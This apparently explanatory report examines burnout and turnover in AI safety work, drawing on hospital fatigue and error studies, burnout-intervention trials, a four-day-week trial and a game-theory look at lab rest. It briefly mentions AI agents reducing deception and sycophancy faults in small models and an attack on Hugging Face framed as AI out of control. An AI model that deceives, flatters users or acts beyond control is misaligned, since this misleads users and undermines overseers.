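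The harm from turnover is clearer in what happened to the team's plan. OpenAI had announced a four-year programme, but within a year its two leaders had left and the team no longer existed. Parts of the research continued in other groups and at Anthropic, but nobody at OpenAI was still responsible for finishing the programme on schedule.

### Tired staff who stay

Exhausted employees who stay may make more mistakes. No one has published a study of fatigue and error among AI evaluators, so the best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can count errors and infections.

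The largest review, by Lambert Zixin Li and colleagues in 2024, pooled 85 studies of 288,581 nurses in 32 countries. Burnout was associated with more medication errors (a difference of 0.30 standard deviations), more patient falls (0.12) and more care left undone (0.58). Burned-out nurses also rated the safety culture of their workplaces much lower (0.68). The review found no clear link between burnout and pressure ulcers or death rates.

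The larger differences tend to involve nurses' own judgements. A burned-out nurse may judge the same ward more harshly, and a badly run ward may cause both burnout and errors. A 2008 study by Amy Fahrenkopf and colleagues avoided the first problem by checking records for medication errors made by 123 trainee paediatricians at three American children's hospitals. Trainees with burnout made errors about as often as the others, although they reported more errors. Trainees with depression made about six times as many errors as those without it.

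That result is a reason not to assume that everyone who feels burned out is doing worse work, and it adds to the case for checking for depression when someone reports burnout. But only 24 of the trainees were depressed, so the sixfold figure is imprecise.

Randomised trials of trainee doctors' schedules are better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues ran the first major trial in the intensive care units of one Boston hospital and published it in 2004. Trainees made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule with shorter shifts and fewer hours a week.

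Two much larger trials found no such benefit. In 2016 Karl Bilimoria and colleagues reported a trial in 117 American surgical training programmes, some of which kept the usual limits on shift length while others could waive them. Death or serious complications affected 9.0% of patients under the usual limits and 9.1% under the flexible rules. The iCOMPARE trial, in 63 internal medicine programmes, also found that flexible shifts did not lead to meaningfully more deaths.

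In both trials, the two groups had the same cap of 80 hours a week, averaged over several weeks. In iCOMPARE, trainees slept an average of 6.85 hours a day under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes. The trials are good evidence that limiting shift length did little for patients, but they cannot show that an 80-hour week is as safe as a 50-hour one because neither tested a 50-hour limit.

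In a fourth trial, reported by Landrigan and colleagues in 2020, trainees made serious errors more often on shorter shifts, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients each trainee looked after. Six children's intensive care units alternated between schedules. Trainees made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when their shifts were limited to 16 hours, and 79 when they worked 24 hours or more. They looked after an average of 8.8 patients each on the shorter schedule, compared with 6.7 on the longer one.

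An AI lab could repeat that mistake by sending evaluators home earlier without giving them fewer models to test. Handing work over is also risky, because the next person may not know what the last one noticed. Fatigue may matter less where several people check each result. It probably matters more in tasks that depend on one person noticing something odd, as much of the testing of a new model does.

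### Ways in which turnover can help

When a safety researcher moves from one lab to another, the field keeps her skills. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic, and Brundage's auditing organisation depends on what he learned inside a lab. As labs publish less, researchers may be spreading more knowledge by changing jobs. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers in 2025, so some of its methods may reach other safety teams mainly when people who know them move.

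Newcomers can also benefit when an established figure leaves. In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues studied the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. Collaborators published less in those areas afterwards, but people who had never worked with the dead scientist published 8% more, and their papers drew many citations. A lab with one dominant view of alignment might benefit in a similar way when a leading researcher leaves.

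Moves between labs might make the world less safe if they all go in one direction, even if no one leaves the field. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. That ratio partly reflects the companies' sizes, and it covers all engineers, not just those working on safety. But if safety researchers follow the same route, the most cautious people will gather at one lab while other labs build similarly powerful models with less internal criticism.

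Resignations can also inform the public. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million in two days for Sharma's, according to Fortune (2026). The timing helped Coxon's post, according to a second Fortune article (2026), because the public was anxious after the attack on Hugging Face, which had given people a concrete example of AI out of control.

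A post's view count is a weak measure of what its readers learned. Coxon's post contains no documents and describes no new incident. Its main inside information is that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two Anthropic team leaders who had not resigned then supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

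Their replies were arguably better evidence than Coxon's resignation, because both men still worked on the problem and had more to lose by speaking. His resignation prompted them to speak, but his warning would have been easier to dismiss if everyone who agreed with him had already left.

AI systems might also do some of a departing researcher's work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A lab that loses someone who did this kind of work may now recover that person's output quickly.

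It helped the agents that someone had already defined each fault and how to measure it. Models are much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%.

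Experts disagree about many proposals, so the test may partly measure whether a model shares their tastes. Even so, it suggests that automation will replace some people who leave better than others. A lab could lose a researcher who ran well-defined experiments and barely slow down, but losing someone who knew which experiments to run would matter more than before, because she could have directed dozens of agents. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes companies placing extraordinary value on the few people who can direct research, even as they automate more of it.

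### How much work the field loses

After Greenberg described his survey, someone who works in AI safety asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 to estimate how much output the field loses to poor mental health. The estimate was 6% to 7%, with an 80% chance that the true value was between about 3% and 13%. The person who asked had only skimmed the model's reasoning, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

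In a field of 1,100 full-time staff, a 6.5% loss of output would be equivalent to losing the work of about 70 people. This estimate calls for caution because a simple assumption can reproduce it. In Greenberg's survey, 52% said that psychological challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. If each of them lost an eighth of their output and nobody else lost any, the total loss would be 6.5%. It would be 2.6% if they each lost a twentieth, and 13% if they each lost a quarter. Nobody has measured how much they actually lose, so the model's range could come almost entirely from a guess about what "moderate" means.

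Self-selection may also have inflated the 52%. If the true share were a quarter, the central estimate would fall to about 3%. The field would also gain less from relieving people's distress if some of them then worked less hard.

A percentage of output counts all work equally, but if a tired evaluator overlooks a dangerous ability in a model, the harm has little to do with how many hours she lost. Turnover also reduces output. If 15% of staff leave each year, and recruiting and training each replacement takes six months of one person's work, the field loses a further 7.5%. Both inputs are invented but modest, and they suggest that departures could reduce output about as much as strain among those who remain.

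About 80% of MATS alumni still work in AI safety, which may suggest that few people are lost for good, but this figure measures retention in the field rather than by an employer. About three-quarters of MATS fellows now continue into a 6- to 12-month extension. In separate data on 647 people who had completed later-stage fellowships, 11.1% went on to do another one.

The 80% also depends on how recently people finished. Suppose a programme had 100 graduates three years ago, 200 two years ago and 400 last year, and that 13.5% of those remaining leave the field each year. About 80% of all 700 would still be in it, because most of them finished only last year. But at that rate, more than half of each year's graduates would leave within five years. MATS could make the retention rate clear by publishing the share of each year's fellows who are still in the field, and how many of the others left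 because of their health.

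## What reduces burnout in this kind of work

An employer can try to reduce burnout by helping people cope with their jobs, for example through coaching or mindfulness classes, or by changing the jobs themselves. Changing the jobs tends to work better in controlled studies, but the evidence is weaker than supporters of this approach often suggest. Most of it comes from hospitals, and no published trial appears to have tested either approach at an AI lab.

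### Trials with doctors

*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) pooled 20 comparisons between programmes to reduce burnout and control groups, involving 1,550 doctors. Eighteen of the comparisons came from randomised trials. Most control groups carried on as usual or were on a waiting list. On average, the programmes reduced exhaustion by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the control groups, or about 3 points on the 54-point exhaustion scale of the Maslach Burnout Inventory.

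In twelve comparisons, help for individual doctors, such as mindfulness, exercise or communication training, reduced exhaustion by 0.18 standard deviations (1.7 points). In the other eight, changes by the organisation, mostly to shifts and workload, reduced it by 0.45 (4 points). A doctor's score would drop by 4 points if four of the scale's nine symptoms went from once a week to a few times a month.

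Two of the schedule changes resemble choices an AI lab might face. In a Canadian trial with 34 intensive care doctors, one doctor normally covered a unit for a whole week and took calls from home at night. When colleagues worked the nights instead, exhaustion was 0.95 standard deviations lower, though the true effect could have been from 0.11 to 1.79. In an American hospital, exhaustion among 62 doctors was 0.44 standard deviations lower when they worked two-week rotations instead of four-week ones. A lab could try similar changes for engineers who monitor training runs overnight, or for the "captains" who watch a new model's outputs.

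The programmes lasted between two weeks and nine months, and some researchers checked the results only a day after the programme ended. All the doctors had agreed to take part, and the researchers did not select anyone for being badly burned out. The results are therefore weak evidence about how to help an engineer who is already exhausted.

Later reviews are less encouraging. Haslam, Tuia and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Randomized Trials Testing Interventions*, found 38 randomised trials. In the 20 they could pool, exhaustion fell by only 1.11 points, a drop they considered too small to matter clinically. Coaching accounted for most of the benefit, and schedule changes did not reliably help. The typical trial had 60 participants and lasted about five months. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, which may have led them to report feeling better.

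*Prevention of burnout syndrome in physicians* (Krebs, Jung and Arrich, 2025) estimated a reduction in burnout of 0.32 from 22 studies of 1,687 doctors. The estimate halved to 0.16 without the eight studies with the highest risk of bias. Only two studies tested changes to working conditions, and the review excluded trials that assigned whole wards or clinics to a programme together. Hospitals often have to change a rota for everyone at once, so this exclusion probably removed some of the most relevant evidence.

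For *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout*, Bes, Shoman and colleagues (2023) searched for studies of workplace changes in any occupation, but 12 of their 13 samples came from health care and only three came from randomised trials. Exhaustion fell by 0.30 overall and by 0.44 where employers changed the workload. It fell by 0.54 where employers combined workplace changes with help for individuals, but only two studies tested this combination. Bes and colleagues rated the quality of this evidence as very low.

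*Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace* (Araújo, Bártolo and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 11 studies and finds mostly short-term benefits. Its definition of organisational change is loose enough to include mindfulness courses and personalised music for nurses. In a Swedish trial that fits the term better, health care staff spent 17 months using a system for measuring and improving their own productivity. They gained more control over their work, but their exhaustion did not reliably change. Giving people more control may not reduce exhaustion if they still have too much to do.

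### Coaching, classes and apps

Coaching has the best evidence among programmes for individual doctors. *Efficacy of Individual-Level Interventions to Mitigate the Risk for Burnout* (2025), by George Collett and colleagues, pooled 99 randomised trials with 9,330 health workers. Coaching reduced doctors' exhaustion by 0.37 standard deviations. Mindfulness had a larger estimated effect, at 0.46, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an increase in doctors' exhaustion. Mindfulness seemed to help nurses and midwives much more (0.90), though the researchers had low confidence in that figure too.

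All 99 trials tested help for individuals, so they cannot show whether changing the job works better. In an editorial quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *What Strategies Help Reduce Burnout in Health Care Professionals?* (2025), Colin West called for more studies of system-wide changes.

Many employers offer wellbeing programmes that are less intensive than coaching. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) used survey data from 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations to compare participants in such programmes with non-participants. The programmes included mindfulness, resilience training, relaxation classes and apps, according to the publisher's announcement, *Do individual-level mental health interventions improve employees' wellbeing?* (2024). Participants were no better off on a range of wellbeing measures.

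This was a survey rather than a trial, so it could have missed a real benefit. If a course raised wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, but the people who chose it had started 0.2 below their colleagues, the two groups would look the same afterwards. Even so, high enrolment in a meditation app is not good evidence that a lab's staff are recovering.

### The four-day week

A four-day week is a much larger change to the job. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues tested it on full pay in six-month trials with 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, as Scientific American reported in *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* (July 2025). Beforehand, each organisation spent about eight weeks reorganising its work and cutting unnecessary meetings.

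Among employees on the shorter week, average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 out of 10, according to The Jerusalem Post. The researchers also surveyed 285 employees at 12 companies that had kept their usual hours, and those on the shorter week fared better, Scimex reports. Better sleep and less fatigue seemed to explain much of the difference. Wellbeing was still high 12 months after the start.

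The organisations volunteered for the shorter week and were not randomly assigned to it. Their staff may have exaggerated the benefits, hoping to keep the extra day off. Some of the improvement could have come from fewer pointless meetings. More than 90% of the companies kept the four-day week, which suggests they were satisfied with their staff's output, but the researchers did not measure company-wide productivity. Many participants were non-profits, according to an expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*, so the results may apply better to small AI safety organisations than to frontier labs.

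HealthDay reports that people cut their week by five hours on average, and that those who cut more tended to benefit more. An engineer who works 80 hours a week would still work 75 after a five-hour cut. If she cut her hours by a fifth, she would work 64, about where output peaked in the munitions factory. Her lab might lose little work if the same pattern held at 80 hours.

### Changing jobs in AI

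Several changes could make work on AI less exhausting. No trial has tested any of them in this field, so the table shows the closest evidence for each.

| Change | Demand it lowers or resource it adds | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least two people who can run each important test | Lowers night and weekend cover; adds support | Controlled studies of doctors' rotas |
| Quiet weeks after a release | Lowers hours; adds time to recover | The four-day-week trial |
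| Protected leave | Adds job security and time to recover | Reports of staff who needed leave |
| Better managers | Lowers confusion about goals; adds support and feedback | Surveys of technology workers |
| Longer grants | Lowers time spent on applications; adds job security | Data on where fellows go next |
| Therapists who understand the subject | Adds emotional support | Trials of therapy in general |

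If each evaluator is away one day in twenty, nobody is available to run a test that only one person knows how to run on one day in twenty. Training a second person reduces that to one day in 400, if their absences are independent. The training needs to happen during a quiet period, well before a release. Managers also have to avoid giving the pair twice as many models to test.

Quiet weeks after a release help only if the next deadline moves too. If a team takes two weeks off but still has to finish its next model on the original date, it has to do the same work in less time. Managers should schedule the break before the release, since afterwards there will usually be an urgent reason to postpone it.

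A lab could make medical leave easier to take by letting shares vest during it and guaranteeing that employees can return to their projects. An engineer whose shares stop vesting during leave has a strong reason to keep working while ill. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute have already taken leave for psychological difficulties.

Manager quality was the strongest predictor of burnout in Segal and Rachitsky's survey of technology workers. A manager could start by asking the team what to change. In one study that Bes and colleagues reviewed, health workers met for three hours a month for six months to identify their main sources of stress, plan changes and check whether those changes had worked. Across the studies that involved staff in this way, exhaustion fell by 0.34 standard deviations.

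Longer grants would leave researchers more time for research. If applying for the next position takes two weeks, that is 15% of a three-month fellowship but only 4% of a year-long one. However, funders could support fewer people at a time and would be slower to stop paying for failing projects. Deciding on renewals two months before a grant ends would reduce researchers' uncertainty about funding with fewer drawbacks.

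### Therapy and peer support

The therapist Hannah Boettcher told 80,000 Hours that psychotherapy has a large effect compared with no treatment, about 0.8 standard deviations. That would make the average patient better off than about 79% of untreated people. The figure covers therapy in general, so it can't be compared directly with the smaller effects of burnout programmes. It is a good reason to offer therapy to staff who turn out to have depression or an anxiety disorder.

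Boettcher said that the type of therapy matters less than whether patients trust their therapist, feel understood and expect to get better. This may be the best argument for therapists who know about AI risk, even if they don't share their patients' views about AI. A patient is unlikely to feel understood if she has to spend several sessions convincing her therapist that she is not delusional.

Low uptake may be a bigger problem than a shortage of coaches and therapists. One directory aimed at effective altruists lists 80 of them, but a coach with nearly five years' experience recalled only about a dozen enquiries from that community outside conferences. People may not know that help exists or may feel guilty about taking time for it. Employers could provide it during working hours. In one of the physician trials, a hospital gave doctors a paid hour every other week for discussion groups,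 so attending did not make their day longer.

Rethink Wellbeing runs peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A grant makes the groups free to join, and the organisation wants to reach more people in AI safety. Its operations lead wrote that, based on earlier groups, the support could add 4 to 8 productive hours a week.

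That is 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week, which would be an impressive result for a free programme. But the claim comes from the provider, whose operations lead mentioned no comparison group, and the earlier participants were ambitious altruists in general, not specifically people who build AI. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Someone who joined after her productive hours fell from 30 a week to 20 might have regained five of the lost hours without help.

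Productive hours can also rise without burnout falling, since a participant could get more done by working later. Rethink Wellbeing could test its programme by randomly choosing half of the applicants to start immediately and the rest to start two months later. Comparing the two groups' exhaustion and working hours just before the second group began would show much more than comparing participants before and after the programme. The organisation says it has trouble reaching people, so it might need several rounds to recruit enough participants.

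Informal contact with peers elsewhere may also help. A person who had worked in another safety-critical industry recalled meeting regularly with counterparts at other companies to solve technical problems. The meetings also made those problems feel less like one person's burden. AI evaluators could hold similar meetings if their employers agreed on what they could share.

### Why one lab may find rest costly

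OpenAI gave most of its staff a week off in the summer of 2025. Wired reported that many had been working 80 hours a week and that executives planned to work through the break. Meta had already hired several OpenAI researchers and was recruiting more. In a leaked message, an OpenAI leader warned staff that Meta knew about the break and would use it to pressure them to make quick decisions while they were apart from their colleagues.

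When everyone at a company takes a break together, employees don't fall behind their colleagues as they might on individual holidays. Schor told Scientific American that a four-day week does not harm anyone's career prospects when the whole organisation adopts it. OpenAI's engineers probably also got fewer messages during the company-wide week off, but the company could still fall behind its rivals.

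Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week off is worth 2 points to a lab because its staff make fewer mistakes and fewer of them resign. If one lab rests while its rival works, the rival gains 3 points of competitive advantage and the resting lab loses 3. The first lab's results would be:

| | Rival rests | Rival works |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab rests** | 2 | −1 |
| **Lab works** | 3 | 0 |

The lab does better by working, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both work and score 0, although each would have scored 2 if both had rested.

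The outcome changes if labs lose less by resting than they think. If a lab lost only 1 point of competitive advantage by resting while its rival worked, it would do better to rest whatever the rival did. A loss that small is plausible when people are tired enough to be making serious mistakes. Executives may overestimate the loss because they can see a week without work but not the mistakes that rested staff avoid.

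No published figures show whether OpenAI's staff came back less exhausted or how many accepted Meta's offers that week. Similar breaks at frontier labs are hard to find in public reports from 2026. Anthropic's six-week training delay is the nearest thing to a slowdown, but the company did not present it as rest for staff.

A lab could avoid a visible pause by letting each team rest after its own release. Rivals would have less chance to exploit the break, but colleagues still working would be tempted to send questions to people on leave, so the lab would have to name someone else to answer them.

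### Limits that apply to every lab

A shared limit on pace across labs could remove much of the penalty for resting, because each lab would gain less by working while the others stopped. The 80-hour weekly cap on American trainee doctors works similarly because it applies across hospitals, but such a limit can still allow very long weeks.

Slower releases might not shorten anyone's week, because labs could use the extra time to run more experiments. Office workers similarly filled the time that AI tools saved them with more tasks. A limit would help staff more if it targeted the part of the schedule that wears them out.

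A minimum testing period before each release could reduce burnout. Suppose that testing a model takes 900 hours of work and an institute has six people to do it. If they receive the model 10 days before release, each has to work 15 hours every day. If they receive it 30 days before, they can take weekends off and work about seven hours a day. The benefit would disappear if labs sent them three models at once.

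Labs would struggle to arrange such limits by themselves. An agreement between competitors to restrict hours or output might break competition law, and each company would suspect the others of cheating. Governments could enforce a testing period more easily than a limit on hours, because they can check when a lab gave evaluators access to a model but not whether a researcher was working at home. Labs bound by the rule would still face pressure from competitors in countries without it.

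### Whether to talk less about the mission

Managers could also appeal to the mission less often, which might help staff feel less guilty about resting. No study appears to have tested this in AI. It could easily do harm, because a sense of calling may be much of what makes the work feel worthwhile. Staff who believe AI is dangerous will not stop believing it because their chief executive mentions it less, and some might see the change as dishonest.

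A safer approach is to keep the mission but stop using it as a reason to skip rest. A manager can tell an evaluator that her test matters and still send her home at six. The manager can also praise people for handing work over well, not only for staying all night to finish it.

Boettcher told 80,000 Hours that people who try to do as much good as possible are used to asking how a project falls short, and can easily start asking the same question about themselves. She advises them to judge their performance separately from their worth. She also argues for leaving some capacity unused, since people who put all their spare energy into work are always close to exhaustion and may eventually need a much longer break. She admits she finds this hard herself.

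Recruiters should be careful with mission language too. An anonymous survey response posted below the interview describes someone who left a job working with children after becoming convinced that effective altruism needed them. They were unhappy and unproductive for years, and when they tried to go back, they could no longer do their old job as well. They wished someone had suggested trying a project alongside their existing commitments first. This is one person's experience, but a part-time trial is a small commitment and lets people find out how the work affects them before they give up a career.

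A lab could test how the messages it sends staff before a release affect burnout. It could randomly assign half of its teams to receive a message that stresses what is at stake, and send the others only the dates and tasks. It could then compare the teams' hours, sleep, exhaustion and ratings of how worthwhile the work felt. If the teams that received only dates and tasks worked fewer hours and found the work no less meaningful, managers could stop invoking the stakes before each deadline without giving up the mission.
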